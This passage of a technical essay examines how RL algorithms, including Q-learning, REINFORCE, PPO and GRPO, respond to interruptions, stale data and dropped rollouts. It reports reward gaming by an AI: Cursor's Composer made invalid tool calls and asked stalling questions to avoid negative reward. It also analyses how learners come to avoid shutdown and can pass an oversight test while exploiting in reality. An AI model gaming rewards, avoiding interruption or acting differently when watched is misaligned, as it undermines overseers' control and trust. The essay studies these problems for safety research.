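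A designer can nevertheless get both behaviours from Q-learning by changing what it records. If the designer records the action the drunk agent chose in the whisky environment, instead of the random one it took, the staggering becomes part of the environment, so "right" often doesn't move the agent right after it drinks. Q-learning then learns that the gold is hard to reach after drinking and, as Langlois and Everitt point out, avoids the whisky. For the off switch, the designer keeps recording the executed action. Q-learning is off-policy in both cases, but it ignores one intervention and avoids the other.

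### Three questions about an intervention

To predict how a learner will respond to an intervention, one therefore needs the answers to three questions:

1. Does the training data record the intervention as an action of the agent, or as part of the environment?
2. Whose future actions does the learning target assume: those the policy would choose, or those that are actually executed?
3. Can the intervention depend on the whole policy, or only on the current state and the action chosen there?

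Engineers answer the question about recording differently depending on what they want the agent to learn. One well-studied case is a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions before they reach the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the agent learns from the executed action and the reward it earned, and the designer has two options for the unsafe action that the agent proposed. The designer can punish it, so that the agent learns to stop proposing it, or give it the reward that the safe replacement earned, which leaves the agent no reason to avoid it. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the part of a shielded agent that estimates values learn from the executed action as well as the proposed one.

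Penalizing a policy for triggering safety interventions can be useful. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that training on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor improved when they subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the safety check engaged. The check engages only for actions it can't verify as safe, so a policy that learns to avoid triggering it also learns to act more safely. But an operator who stops a robot for reasons unrelated to its task would not want it to learn to avoid being stopped.

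Penalizing interventions also removes the protection that Q-learning otherwise offers. The proofs cover interventions that change the agent's action, not ones that change its reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) deliberately use such a penalty to train a policy to avoid interventions. They record each emergency stop as a reward of −1 and train the policy with an off-policy variant of Q-learning that reuses old data.

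In their setting, the true reward is unknown and the stops are the main evidence of what the supervisor wants, so a learner that ignored them would have little to learn from. But learning only to avoid stops isn't enough. In one example, a supervisor stops a simulated spacecraft when it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method that only minimised interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Their method, which also favours actions that an existing, partly competent policy would take, learned to land.

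A target can depend partly on executed actions and partly on intended ones. In Rainbow's three-step target, the rewards come from executed actions, while the last term assumes the best possible actions afterwards. The more executed steps a target contains, the more the consequences of an intervention can affect the estimate. REINFORCE uses the return of the whole episode, so its target contains only executed actions.

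Even a policy that learns the right values despite interruptions may need to know when one has happened. A drone's controller, for example, may keep a memory of recent traffic. If a pilot takes over for a few seconds, that memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the controller didn't choose. Conrad, Panda and colleagues found in simulation that such takeovers raised the risk of a collision after the controller regained control (*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, 2026). They then gave the controller a signal that its last action had been replaced, along with the action it had proposed. Their best design had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard controller with memory. An agent can therefore use information about interruptions to estimate its current state while remaining indifferent to them when it chooses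 what to do.

Changing the records can do less when an intervention's effect depends on the whole policy. Treating an intervention as part of the environment works if its effect depends only on what the policy does in the current state. In Simulation-Oversight, the result of choosing "exploit" in reality depends on what the policy would do in the simulation. An algorithm that learns a value for each state and action can't represent that connection, but one that scores whole policies can take advantage of it, as the evolution strategy did.

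A smaller experiment by Langlois and Everitt includes REINFORCE, the only policy-gradient method they tested. The agent chooses among three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1, but the environment tends to give it a lever to which its policy assigns a low probability. An agent that always chooses the best lever gets it only about 2% of the time. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa did this and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst lever with 65% probability and the best with 2%, and earned 0.55.

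REINFORCE divided its probability almost equally between the best lever and the middle one and earned −0.54, the lowest score. Q-learning ignored the modification and the evolution strategy found a way to benefit from it, but REINFORCE did neither. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

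## What "off-policy" means in the training of language models

Engineers who train language models usually call training off-policy when the model they are updating differs from whatever produced the training text. PPO and GRPO compensate for that difference with importance weights. Q-learning, by contrast, is called off-policy because of its learning target.

### The PPO and GRPO objectives

Both algorithms move the parameters uphill on this quantity, averaged over the tokens in a batch:

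```
min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) − β·KL(π, π_ref)

ρ = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)
```

The ratio ρ is the importance weight of a single token. It is the token's probability under π, the model in training, divided by its probability under π_old, the model that wrote the token. If the token had a probability of 0.30 when the old model wrote it and has 0.36 now, ρ is 1.2. For a fresh sample, ρ is 1, so the gradient of ρ·A is A times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The first update on fresh data is therefore REINFORCE with a baseline, apart from the penalty term.

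A is the advantage, and the two algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each point in the text. If the critic predicts 0.4 and the response ends up earning 1, the advantage at that point is 0.6 in the simplest version. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

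A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If two of eight responses are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of a correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58.

The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Because the formula takes the smaller of two terms, the limit applies on one side only:

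| Ratio ρ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Gradient | Gradient |
| Below 0.8 | Gradient | No gradient |

A token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. But if a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen, its weight has no upper limit, so a ratio of 50 multiplies its gradient by 50.

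The last term is an optional penalty for differing from the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) omit the penalty in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, following earlier work.

### Five kinds of mismatch

The most discussed mismatch comes from older weights. Some responses take much longer to generate than others, and a system that waits for the slowest one leaves expensive processors idle. Asynchronous systems therefore keep some processors generating responses while others update the model. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of version 8 of a model learning from a batch with responses from versions 5 and 7. The importance weight turns an average over the old versions' responses into an average over the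 current version's. The weighting adds noise, which increases as the versions differ more.

A single response can also contain tokens from several versions of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits a response's staleness into the part that builds up while the response is being written and the part that builds up while it waits in a queue afterwards. If version 10 writes the first half of a response, version 12 writes the second half, and the trainer uses it at version 15, the writing part averages 1 update and the waiting part is 3, for a total staleness of 4.

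Making several updates on one batch creates the same mismatch, even without asynchrony. If the model writes responses to 128 prompts and then learns from 32 prompts at a time, it has already changed three times by the fourth update. The same weight corrects for this, and its denominator is easy to get because the trainer can save the old probabilities once. But clipping removes more tokens from the later updates the more the model changes during the batch.

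Even with identical weights, the sampling and training software can give the same token slightly different probabilities. Engineers typically generate text with a program built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a different one, and the two programs round differently. To correct for this, the denominator of the ratio ρ has to be the probability that the sampler actually used. If the trainer recomputes the denominator with its own software, ρ leaves out the discrepancy, and if it also uses the current weights, ρ is always 1 and makes no correction at all.

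Replay methods store rollouts and reuse them much later. RePO, for example, retrieves earlier responses to a prompt and trains on them alongside fresh ones. ARPO, a variant of GRPO for agents that operate a computer through its screen, stores successful rollouts and inserts one into a group when every fresh attempt has failed. Without the stored rollout, all the rewards would be 0, so all the advantages would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. With one stored success among eight rollouts, the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38.

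Calculating the weight for a stored rollout requires the token probabilities from when it was generated, and the weight gets noisier as the rollout ages. The weight also doesn't account for how rollouts were selected for the buffer. If the old model succeeded once in eight attempts and the buffer keeps only successes, each success is eight times as common in the buffer as in the model's output. A weight based on the old model's token probabilities doesn't correct for that factor of eight. Deleting interrupted episodes causes the same kind of bias.

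Finally, the text may come from another model, from people, or from the same model under a different prompt. Another model's probabilities may be available, though the two models may divide text into different tokens. The probability that a human author would write each word is unknown, so the exact weight can't be computed. If only the prompt differs, both probabilities are easy to compute. For example, an engineer might add a hint to the prompt, sample good answers, and remove the hint before the update. The weight is the answer's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. If the model would almost never have found the answer without the hint, the weight is close to zero, which cancels most of the benefit of the example. Leaving the weight out preserves that benefit, but the update is then closer to imitation than to an estimate of how well the model does by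 itself.

### How small ratios compound

The exact weight for a complete response is the product of its token ratios. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰) if each token is 1% more likely under the current model, and about 0.00004 if each is 1% less likely. The weights average exactly 1 over the old model's responses, so a few very large weights have to be balanced by many close to zero.

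If the 1% differences are random, with as many up as down, they mostly cancel, and the product for 1,000 tokens is typically between about 0.7 and 1.4. This suggests that unbiased rounding errors of this size are fairly harmless. Differences caused by training cancel less, because training tends to push the tokens of a response in the same direction.

GRPO avoids the product by weighting each token with its own ratio. These ratios stay near 1, but they don't account for how likely the current model is to write the text before the token. Suppose the old model began half its answers with a certain word, and training has reduced that probability to 0.00005. The word's own ratio is 0.0001, so it barely affects the update. If the old and current models assign the same probabilities to all the later tokens, those tokens have a ratio of 1 and get a full update, although the current model would almost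 never write the text leading up to them.

Tian and colleagues found that this can make a model's accuracy collapse. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates per batch and loosened the clipping range to between 0 and 5. Accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed. Removing only the tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001 from the update didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did. Their method, μ-GRPO, keeps the loose clipping range but drops any response with a negative advantage that contains such a token. In their main runs, this removed between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model.

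Other methods use one weight for the whole response and limit its size. The table shows four responses with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 6.8 and a limit of 1.2:

| Rule | Weights after the correction |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 6.8 |
| Truncate large weights | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 |
| Mask responses with large weights | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Cap the group's average | 0.12, 0.24, 0.36, 4.08 |

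Truncation and masking reduce the noise, but they also reduce the influence of the responses whose probability has risen most, which biases the estimate. The last rule, group-mass capping by He and colleagues, scales all the weights in a group together. The group's average weight is 2, so the rule multiplies all four weights by 0.6 to bring the average down to 1.2. This shrinks the update without changing the relative influence of the responses. As long as the old and new models remain fairly similar, the bias from capping disappears as the groups grow, because a large group's average weight is close to 1 and the cap rarely applies. Truncating or masking individual responses causes a bias however large the group is.

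### Training with no correction

Without the weights, training on old data can settle on the wrong policy. Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of two ways, each with probability 0.5. Answer 1 has a reward of 1 and answer 2 has a reward of 0.6. The trainer collects many answers, then runs REINFORCE on them until it converges, with no baseline, no weights and no new samples. If p is the current probability of answer 1, the updates climb the function

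0.5 × 1 × log p + 0.5 × 0.6 × log(1 − p)

Its slope is 0.5/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.625. The model ends up giving answer 1 with probability 0.625 and answer 2 with probability 0.375, although always giving answer 1 would earn more. In general, with non-negative rewards, uncorrected REINFORCE converges to probabilities proportional to the behaviour probability times the reward. With importance weights, the updates instead increase the true average reward, p + 0.6(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1.

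Sampling new answers also solves the problem. If the model at 62.5% writes a new set of answers and the trainer repeats the procedure, p rises to 73.5%, and another round raises it to 82%. Even infrequent resampling can therefore make up for much of the missing correction.

With a baseline of 0.8, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.2. If a single parameter h sets the probability of the better answer, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), the average uncorrected gradient is 0.1 at every value of p. With fresh samples it would be 0.4·p·(1 − p), which is only 0.004 at p = 0.99, because the model then rarely gives the worse answer. The old batch still contains just as many worse answers, so the updates keep lowering their probability long after it is negligible. In a model with billions of shared parameters, these updates also change the probabilities of other text.

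### How much staleness training tolerates

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) used plain GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 256 prompts per update. Training was stable with fresh data. Reward and accuracy collapsed around update 220 when the data lagged by 8 updates, around update 150 with a lag of 16, and around update 130 with a lag of 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

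Before each collapse, successive gradients began to point in similar directions, whereas with fresh data they were nearly perpendicular. Gradient alignment control (GAC) measures this alignment at every update. When the alignment is moderately high, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that repeats the previous one, and when it is very high, GAC skips the update. On Qwen3-8B with a lag of 16, plain GRPO averaged 48.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks. GAC averaged 53.7%, almost the same as the 53.8% with fresh data.

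The learning rate matters as much as the lag. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), Song, Xu and colleagues varied both while training two small Llama models with plain GRPO. They copied the current weights to the sampling software every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed, and the results were the same for the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models:

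| Updates between refreshes | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the refresh interval times the learning rate. Every run with a product of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the time, so an unstable run with a low learning rate can appear stable for hundreds of updates. These times are approximate, because Song and colleagues counted a collapse only at the next refresh. They also tried rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ and below with 32 updates between refreshes, and these runs were still stable after about 1,400 updates.

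μ-GRPO far exceeds these limits. Tian and colleagues used 1,024 updates per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the product of the two is about 320 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed. Yet with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, μ-GRPO averaged 48.0% on five mathematics benchmarks and took 18.1 hours, compared with 47.3% and 23.7 hours for standard GRPO with 4 updates per batch. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models, but was 2 points worse on Qwen3-Base-8B. Plain GRPO with 1,024 updates per batch scored 41.8% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it learned less, but it didn't collapse with the usual clipping range.

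The number of refreshes also mattered. Over a fixed total of 4,096 updates, μ-GRPO scored highest with four batches of responses. With a single batch from the original model, its score dropped to 45.7%.

He and colleagues tested delays between these extremes. On Qwen3-1.7B with a fixed delay of 128 updates, plain GRPO scored 35.3% on the MATH500 benchmark. Masking responses with large weights raised this to 55.4%, and capping the group's average raised it to 59.0%. With no delay, all three did about equally well. They also simulated an asynchronous system in which longer responses arrive later, with average delays of about 140 to 160 updates. These are the average scores on six benchmarks when the models sampled their answers:

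| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| GAC | 21.5% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| Masked response weights | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| Capped group average | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

GAC, which had removed nearly all the damage at a lag of 16, made almost no difference here.

Even small lags can slow learning. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on the lag, up to 8 updates. Higher limits slowed improvement during the first 400 updates, most clearly at a limit of 8. Their remedy, PACE (Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness), discards some finished responses when too many are waiting. If the queue should hold 100 responses and holds 150, its target is to reject a third of them. Rejecting the oldest would remove long answers to hard problems, so PACE is less likely to reject a response that took a long time to generate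 if the newer model still gives its text similar probabilities. At the same training time, PACE improved average accuracy by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training, and it matched synchronous training with 47.1% less processor time.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of lag. In the GAC experiments, a lag of 8 means that every response is 8 updates old. In the Llama experiments, which refresh every 8 updates, the lag runs from 0 to 7 and averages 3.5. The PACE experiments set a maximum lag, so the average can be much lower. The same is true of an asynchronous version of μ-GRPO, which allowed lags of up to 1,024 updates and matched the accuracy of GRPO with a maximum lag of 4.

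The updates also differed in size, with 256 prompts each in the GAC and Llama experiments but only 32 in the μ-GRPO experiments. This means 1,024 small updates use only 4 times as many prompts as 32 large ones. Smaller batches also give noisier gradients, and in the model that Song and colleagues use to explain their results, noise makes it harder for stale updates to reinforce each other. But making the batch 8 times smaller increases the noise by a factor of about 2.8, which explains little of a 320-fold difference.

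The correction rule accounts for more of it. μ-GRPO drops the responses that cause the worst instability, while the Llama experiments used plain GRPO. GAC changes only the direction of the update, not how the data is weighted. That may be enough when the old and new models are still similar, but it can't recover information from badly weighted data.

The measures of success differ too. Tian and colleagues tested each model every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the same benchmarks, so their results wouldn't show a decline near the end of a run. Song and colleagues looked specifically for collapse.

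Some of the conflict remains. At the same learning rate, plain GRPO with the usual clipping range didn't collapse with 1,024 updates per batch in one set-up but collapsed within 32 updates in another, and neither experiment isolates the cause. A longer lag also made training collapse sooner in the GAC experiments but not in the Llama experiments, so the Llama limit shouldn't be treated as a constant of GRPO. The broader conclusion that lag and learning rate have to be set together is better supported, because the distance the model has moved harms training, rather than the age of the data as such.

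### Old data and different futures

In all of these experiments, staleness is an error that the correction tries to remove. He and colleagues show that if the trainer weights each complete response by its unlimited ratio, the average gradient is exactly the gradient of the current model's expected reward, however old the response is. This holds only if the old model could have written anything the current model might write, and the system doesn't select responses by how long they took. Delay makes the estimate noisier, but it introduces bias only when the trainer limits the weights to control that noise.

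Q-learning's target differs from the current policy's return even when the current policy generated the data. Suppose a model can start a problem with an ambitious method or a simple one. The simple method earns an average reward of 0.7. The ambitious method earns 1 if carried out correctly and 0 otherwise. The current model succeeds with it 60% of the time, and the old model, which generated the data, succeeded 50% of the time.

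| How the learner values the ambitious method | Value | Preferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 0.6 | Simple |
| Old samples, weighting the whole response | 0.6 | Simple |
| Old samples, weighting only the choice of method | 0.5 | Simple |
| Q-learning with correct values | 1.0 | Ambitious |

The full weight multiplies the old model's successes by 1.2 and its failures by 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6. GRPO's token-level ratios weight only the choice, so the estimate still includes the old model's mistakes in the later steps and stays at 0.5. Q-learning assumes that the model will make no mistakes after its choice.

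The token-level version therefore assumes that a recent copy of the same model will choose the future actions. The difference between that copy and the current model disappears as the copy is updated, whereas Q-learning's target differs from the current policy's return for as long as the policy is imperfect. None of the five kinds of mismatch puts a maximum over future actions into the PPO or GRPO update, so training on old data doesn't give a language model the property that made Q-learning ignore interruptions.

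## What PPO and GRPO learn from interrupted rollouts

In language-model training, most interruptions probably come from software rather than from a person pressing a stop button. The most common is the length limit. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the environment usually decides when an episode ends in classic reinforcement learning, but a language model ends its own response, so the length depends on the policy. Engineers cap the length because very long responses take a lot of compute and can destabilise training. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, stops generation at 20,480 tokens.

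*SIRI* (2025) describes two ways of enforcing such a cap. The trainer can give the overlong response a reward of zero or force the model to stop thinking and write an answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used the second method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. When the reasoning ran too long, their system appended a phrase to end it, and the model wrote its solution from there.

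Agents that use tools or work with real users meet other interruptions too:

| Interruption | What the training data contain | Usual effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Text that breaks off before the answer | Zero or a penalty |
| Timeout | A session with no final result | Zero or a penalty |
| User stop | A partial session, perhaps with a complaint | Low or missing |
| Blocked tool call | The call, followed by a refusal message | Lower chance of success |
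| Forced tokens | Words that the model didn't choose | Depends on the answer that follows |

The three questions about an intervention apply here too. The data normally record the first four interruptions as events in the environment, but can record forced tokens as either the environment's or the model's. PPO and GRPO learn from the reward the rollout received, so their target is based on the actions the system executed. Nearly all of these interruptions depend only on the current text or session. By the test that worked for simple learners, PPO and GRPO should learn to avoid any interruption that lowers their reward.

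### The gradient under interruption

The policy-gradient formula confirms this. What follows is a derivation from that formula, not a published theorem about PPO or GRPO.

The probability of a rollout τ is a product of three parts:

```
P(τ) = [model's choices] × [interruptions] × [environment's responses]
```

The model's part is the product of π(aₜ | sₜ) over the tokens it chose itself. The interruption part contains the chance that someone or something stepped in at each point, along with any tokens that it forced. If the interruption rule doesn't depend on the model's parameters θ, it drops out of the gradient, just as the environment's responses do:

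```
∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]
```

R(τ) is the recorded reward, and J is its average with interruptions included. The update therefore moves the policy toward higher J. The formula doesn't include the reward an interrupted rollout would have earned if it had continued.

A single decision shows how large the effect is. Suppose the model chooses option A with probability p and option B otherwise, and a parameter h controls p as in the earlier example with two actions. The slope of J is

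```
dJ/dh = p(1 − p) · (V_A − V_B),     V_A = G_A − q·D
```

G_A is the average reward for option A without interruptions, q is the probability of an interruption after choosing A, and D is the average reward lost per interruption. For the warehouse robot, going outside has G = 1, q = 0.5 and D = 1, so its recorded value is 0.5. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6. At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025, so the model learns to stay inside. Without interruptions, the slope would be +0.1.

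If interruptions increase the reward, for instance because the system submits a good partial answer on the model's behalf, D is negative and the model learns to seek them. If an interruption stops only rollouts that would have earned nothing, D is zero and the interruption does not harm learning. Forcing an answer makes D smaller but not zero. If an uninterrupted solution is right 70% of the time and a forced one 40% of the time, forcing an answer lowers the reward by 0.3 on average, whereas cutting the response off with a reward of zero lowers it by 0.7.

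Stale samples lead to the same result because the interruption factor cancels in the importance weight, as the environment's factor does. Suppose an old model generated eight rollouts outside and two inside, and rain interrupted four of the outside rollouts. If the current model chooses each option half the time, every outside rollout has a weight of 0.625 and every inside rollout has a weight of 2.5. The weighted average for going outside is still 0.5. Clipping can stop a token from contributing to the gradient, but it never reverses that contribution's direction.

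PPO's critic doesn't change this either if it learns from the recorded rewards. It then predicts 1 for a robot standing outside in dry weather and 0 for one standing in the rain, because the robot always shuts down there. The average of the two is 0.5, which is what ordinary Sarsa learns.

Recording the interruption as the agent's own action helped Q-learning, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because a rollout's reward affects the update to every token in it. If the trainer records a forced "shut down" as a token the model chose, a negative advantage makes that token less likely, which teaches the model not to shut down by itself. The zero reward also still penalizes the decision to go outside.

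### The warehouse as a GRPO group

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for the warehouse task. Four stay inside and earn 0.6 each. The other four go outside, where two get dry weather and earn 1 each, and two get rain and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.357.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Inside (four) | 0.6 | +0.14 |
| Outside, dry (two) | 1 | +1.26 |
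| Outside, rain (two) | 0 | −1.54 |

The average advantage of going outside is −0.14, so the update makes the robot more likely to stay in. If nobody had interrupted the rainy trips, all four would have earned 1, and the advantages would have been +1 for going outside and −1 for staying in.

Real groups rarely contain exactly two rainy trips. With four trips and a 50% chance of rain on each, the possibilities are:

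| Rainy trips | Chance | Average advantage of going outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 25% | +0.24 |
| 2 | 38% | −0.14 |
| 3 | 25% | −0.50 |
| 4 | 6% | −1.00 |

Going outside looks better in nearly a third of the groups, but the average over all groups is −0.12. So a few updates may favor going outside, but over many updates the robot still learns to avoid the rain.

Dividing by the standard deviation shifts the turning point slightly. Without the division, the robot starts to prefer sorting once people interrupt more than 40% of its trips, as in the original example. With the division and four trips in every group, the turning point is about 43%. Avoiding this distortion doesn't seem to reduce performance much. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all.

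The robot can also keep avoiding the outside after the interruptions stop. Once it goes outside only 5% of the time, 66% of groups contain no outside trip. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so the robot gets no evidence that the button is gone. When a group does contain one uninterrupted trip, that trip has a large advantage of 2.65, so recovery is fast once it begins. But if the robot goes outside only 0.1% of the time, it gets no such evidence from more than 99% of groups.

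### Interventions that depend on the whole policy

The derivation assumed that the interruption rule doesn't depend on the model's parameters. If it does, the true gradient has an extra term for how the parameters affect the chance of an interruption. PPO and GRPO leave that term out.

The Simulation-Oversight experiment makes it possible to calculate how much this omits. A supervisor there forces the agent to abort in reality if its policy would exploit a flaw in the simulation. Take an agent that chooses reality and tries to exploit the flaw there, and let e be its probability of exploiting the flaw in simulation. With Langlois and Everitt's payoffs, its average reward is

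```
J = 0.1·e + 0.9·[ 3(1 − e) − 3e ] = 2.7 − 5.3·e
```

The agent would gain a lot by behaving well in simulation, since the slope is −5.3. But a policy gradient credits an action only with the reward of the rollout in which it occurred. The agent acts in simulation in only a tenth of rollouts, and there exploiting gives a reward of 1 and completing the task gives 0. The sampled gradient therefore contains only the +0.1, and the agent learns to exploit more. Choosing reality then gives an average reward of −2.6 and choosing the simulation gives 0.6, so a simple policy-gradient learner should end up in the simulation, as Empirical Sarsa did. Langlois and Everitt didn't run REINFORCE on this task, so this is a prediction.

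This should reassure a supervisor only a little. A language model uses the same parameters in the test and in deployment, so an update in one changes behaviour in the other, and the formula for separate states can't predict the direction of that change. Developers also tend to train several versions and keep the one that scores best. That selection compares whole policies, as an evolution strategy does, and could favour a version that happens to pass the test but misbehaves elsewhere.

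### When the model should learn about the interruption

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. Some are part of the task and need no remedy. The agent should maximise the reward it collects before the limit, and it should know how much time is left. A simulated hopping robot that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance. Other limits exist only to make training convenient, and an agent that treats them as part of the task learns the wrong behaviour.

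The first kind includes response limits that will still apply when customers use the model. Engineers want the model to adapt to such a limit, and several methods teach it to. LCPO, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes, states a length budget in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. *DAPO* adds a penalty that grows steadily from zero at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. For example, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

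The second kind includes an operator's stop, a safety filter that sometimes blocks legitimate tool calls, and a timeout in a busy training cluster. There are four possible remedies for these cases.

### Dropping interrupted rollouts

The easiest fix is to leave interrupted rollouts out of the update. In the warehouse group, this leaves four inside rollouts with a reward of 0.6 and two outside rollouts with a reward of 1. The advantages become +1.41 for going outside and −0.71 for staying in, so the update correctly favors going outside again.

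In practice the trainer drops a rollout by setting its advantage to zero, which is also the advantage of a rollout whose reward equals the baseline. Dropping a rollout therefore has the same effect as giving it the baseline reward, which benefits any rollout that would otherwise have received less.

Suppose a model can choose a method that always earns 0.6 or a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.3. Whenever the gamble starts to fail, something stops it, and the trainer drops the rollout. With a baseline b, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

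```
Gamble:       0.3 · (1 − b) + 0.7 · 0
Sure method:  0.6 − b
```

The gamble wins when 0.3 − 0.3b > 0.6 − b, or when b is greater than 3/7 (about 0.43). If the trainer had kept the failures and given them a reward of 0, the gamble would have been worth 0.3 and would have lost at any baseline.

How far the model shifts towards gambling depends on whether the trainer includes the dropped rollouts in the baseline. If the trainer calculates the baseline from the surviving rollouts only, the baseline is never below 0.6. The model then moves towards gambling every time, and its true success rate falls to 30%, even though every surviving rollout is a success. If the trainer counts the dropped rollouts as zeros in the baseline, and only then removes them from the update, the baseline falls as the model gambles more. The model settles at gambling 57% of the time, for an average reward of 0.43.

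He, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result when training Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, they report that removing truncated responses before calculating the group average raised accuracy on the responses that finished but lowered overall training accuracy. They chose to keep truncated responses and penalise them, because this didn't hold back later training with a longer limit and led to more concise answers.

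*DAPO* reports evidence to the contrary. By default, it gave truncated responses a punitive reward, which can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. Excluding those responses from the update instead raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 and made training more stable. The two results are compatible if truncation mostly stopped sound reasoning in one set-up and unproductive reasoning in the other, though neither experiment measured this directly.

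Other experiments found that dropping overlong responses makes responses longer, as the calculation predicts. *VL Norm* (2025) tested DAPO's techniques on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Dropping overlong responses produced the longest responses of all the variants, probably because exceeding the limit was no longer penalized, and it didn't improve the results. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained coding models and dropped different shares of the truncated responses. The more they dropped, the faster the responses grew towards the limit. When they dropped all of them, performance rose quickly and then fell.

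They kept every truncated response that was already wrong or whose last 128 tokens repeated the 128 before them, and dropped the others with a certain probability. Training was more stable than when they dropped all truncated responses or none. This makes sense because a response that has started to repeat itself was failing before the limit stopped it, so its low reward is real evidence and belongs in the data.

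### The broken tool calls at Cursor

The clearest case of a model exploiting dropped rollouts is Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor trains partly on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting these calls as negative examples.

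Suppose the baseline is 0.6 and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Attempting the task has an average advantage of −0.4. A broken call that the trainer discards has an advantage of 0, so the update favours it over attempting the task. If the trainer instead gives broken calls a reward of 0, their advantage is −0.6, and attempting the task is better.

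A group baseline would weaken this incentive without removing it. On a task with a 20% success rate, GRPO's baseline would be about 0.2, and an attempt would have an average advantage of zero, the same as a discarded call. But if an attempt goes badly and the chance of success drops to 5%, continuing has an average advantage of −0.15, so breaking the call is better. If each user request gets only one response, the baseline has to come from other requests, and the model gains by breaking off hard tasks from the start.

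Jackson and colleagues say that the short cycle keeps their data fully or almost fully on-policy, but Composer still learned the trick. They don't report how often this happened or which algorithm they used, so the case is an example of the mechanism, but we can't tell from it how strong the effect is.

The Composer team also describes a version of this problem in which no data was discarded. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise, Composer's rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Like a discarded call, a question to the user ended the attempt before a bad result could count, though it wasn't an interruption.

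### Reweighting towards the uninterrupted policy

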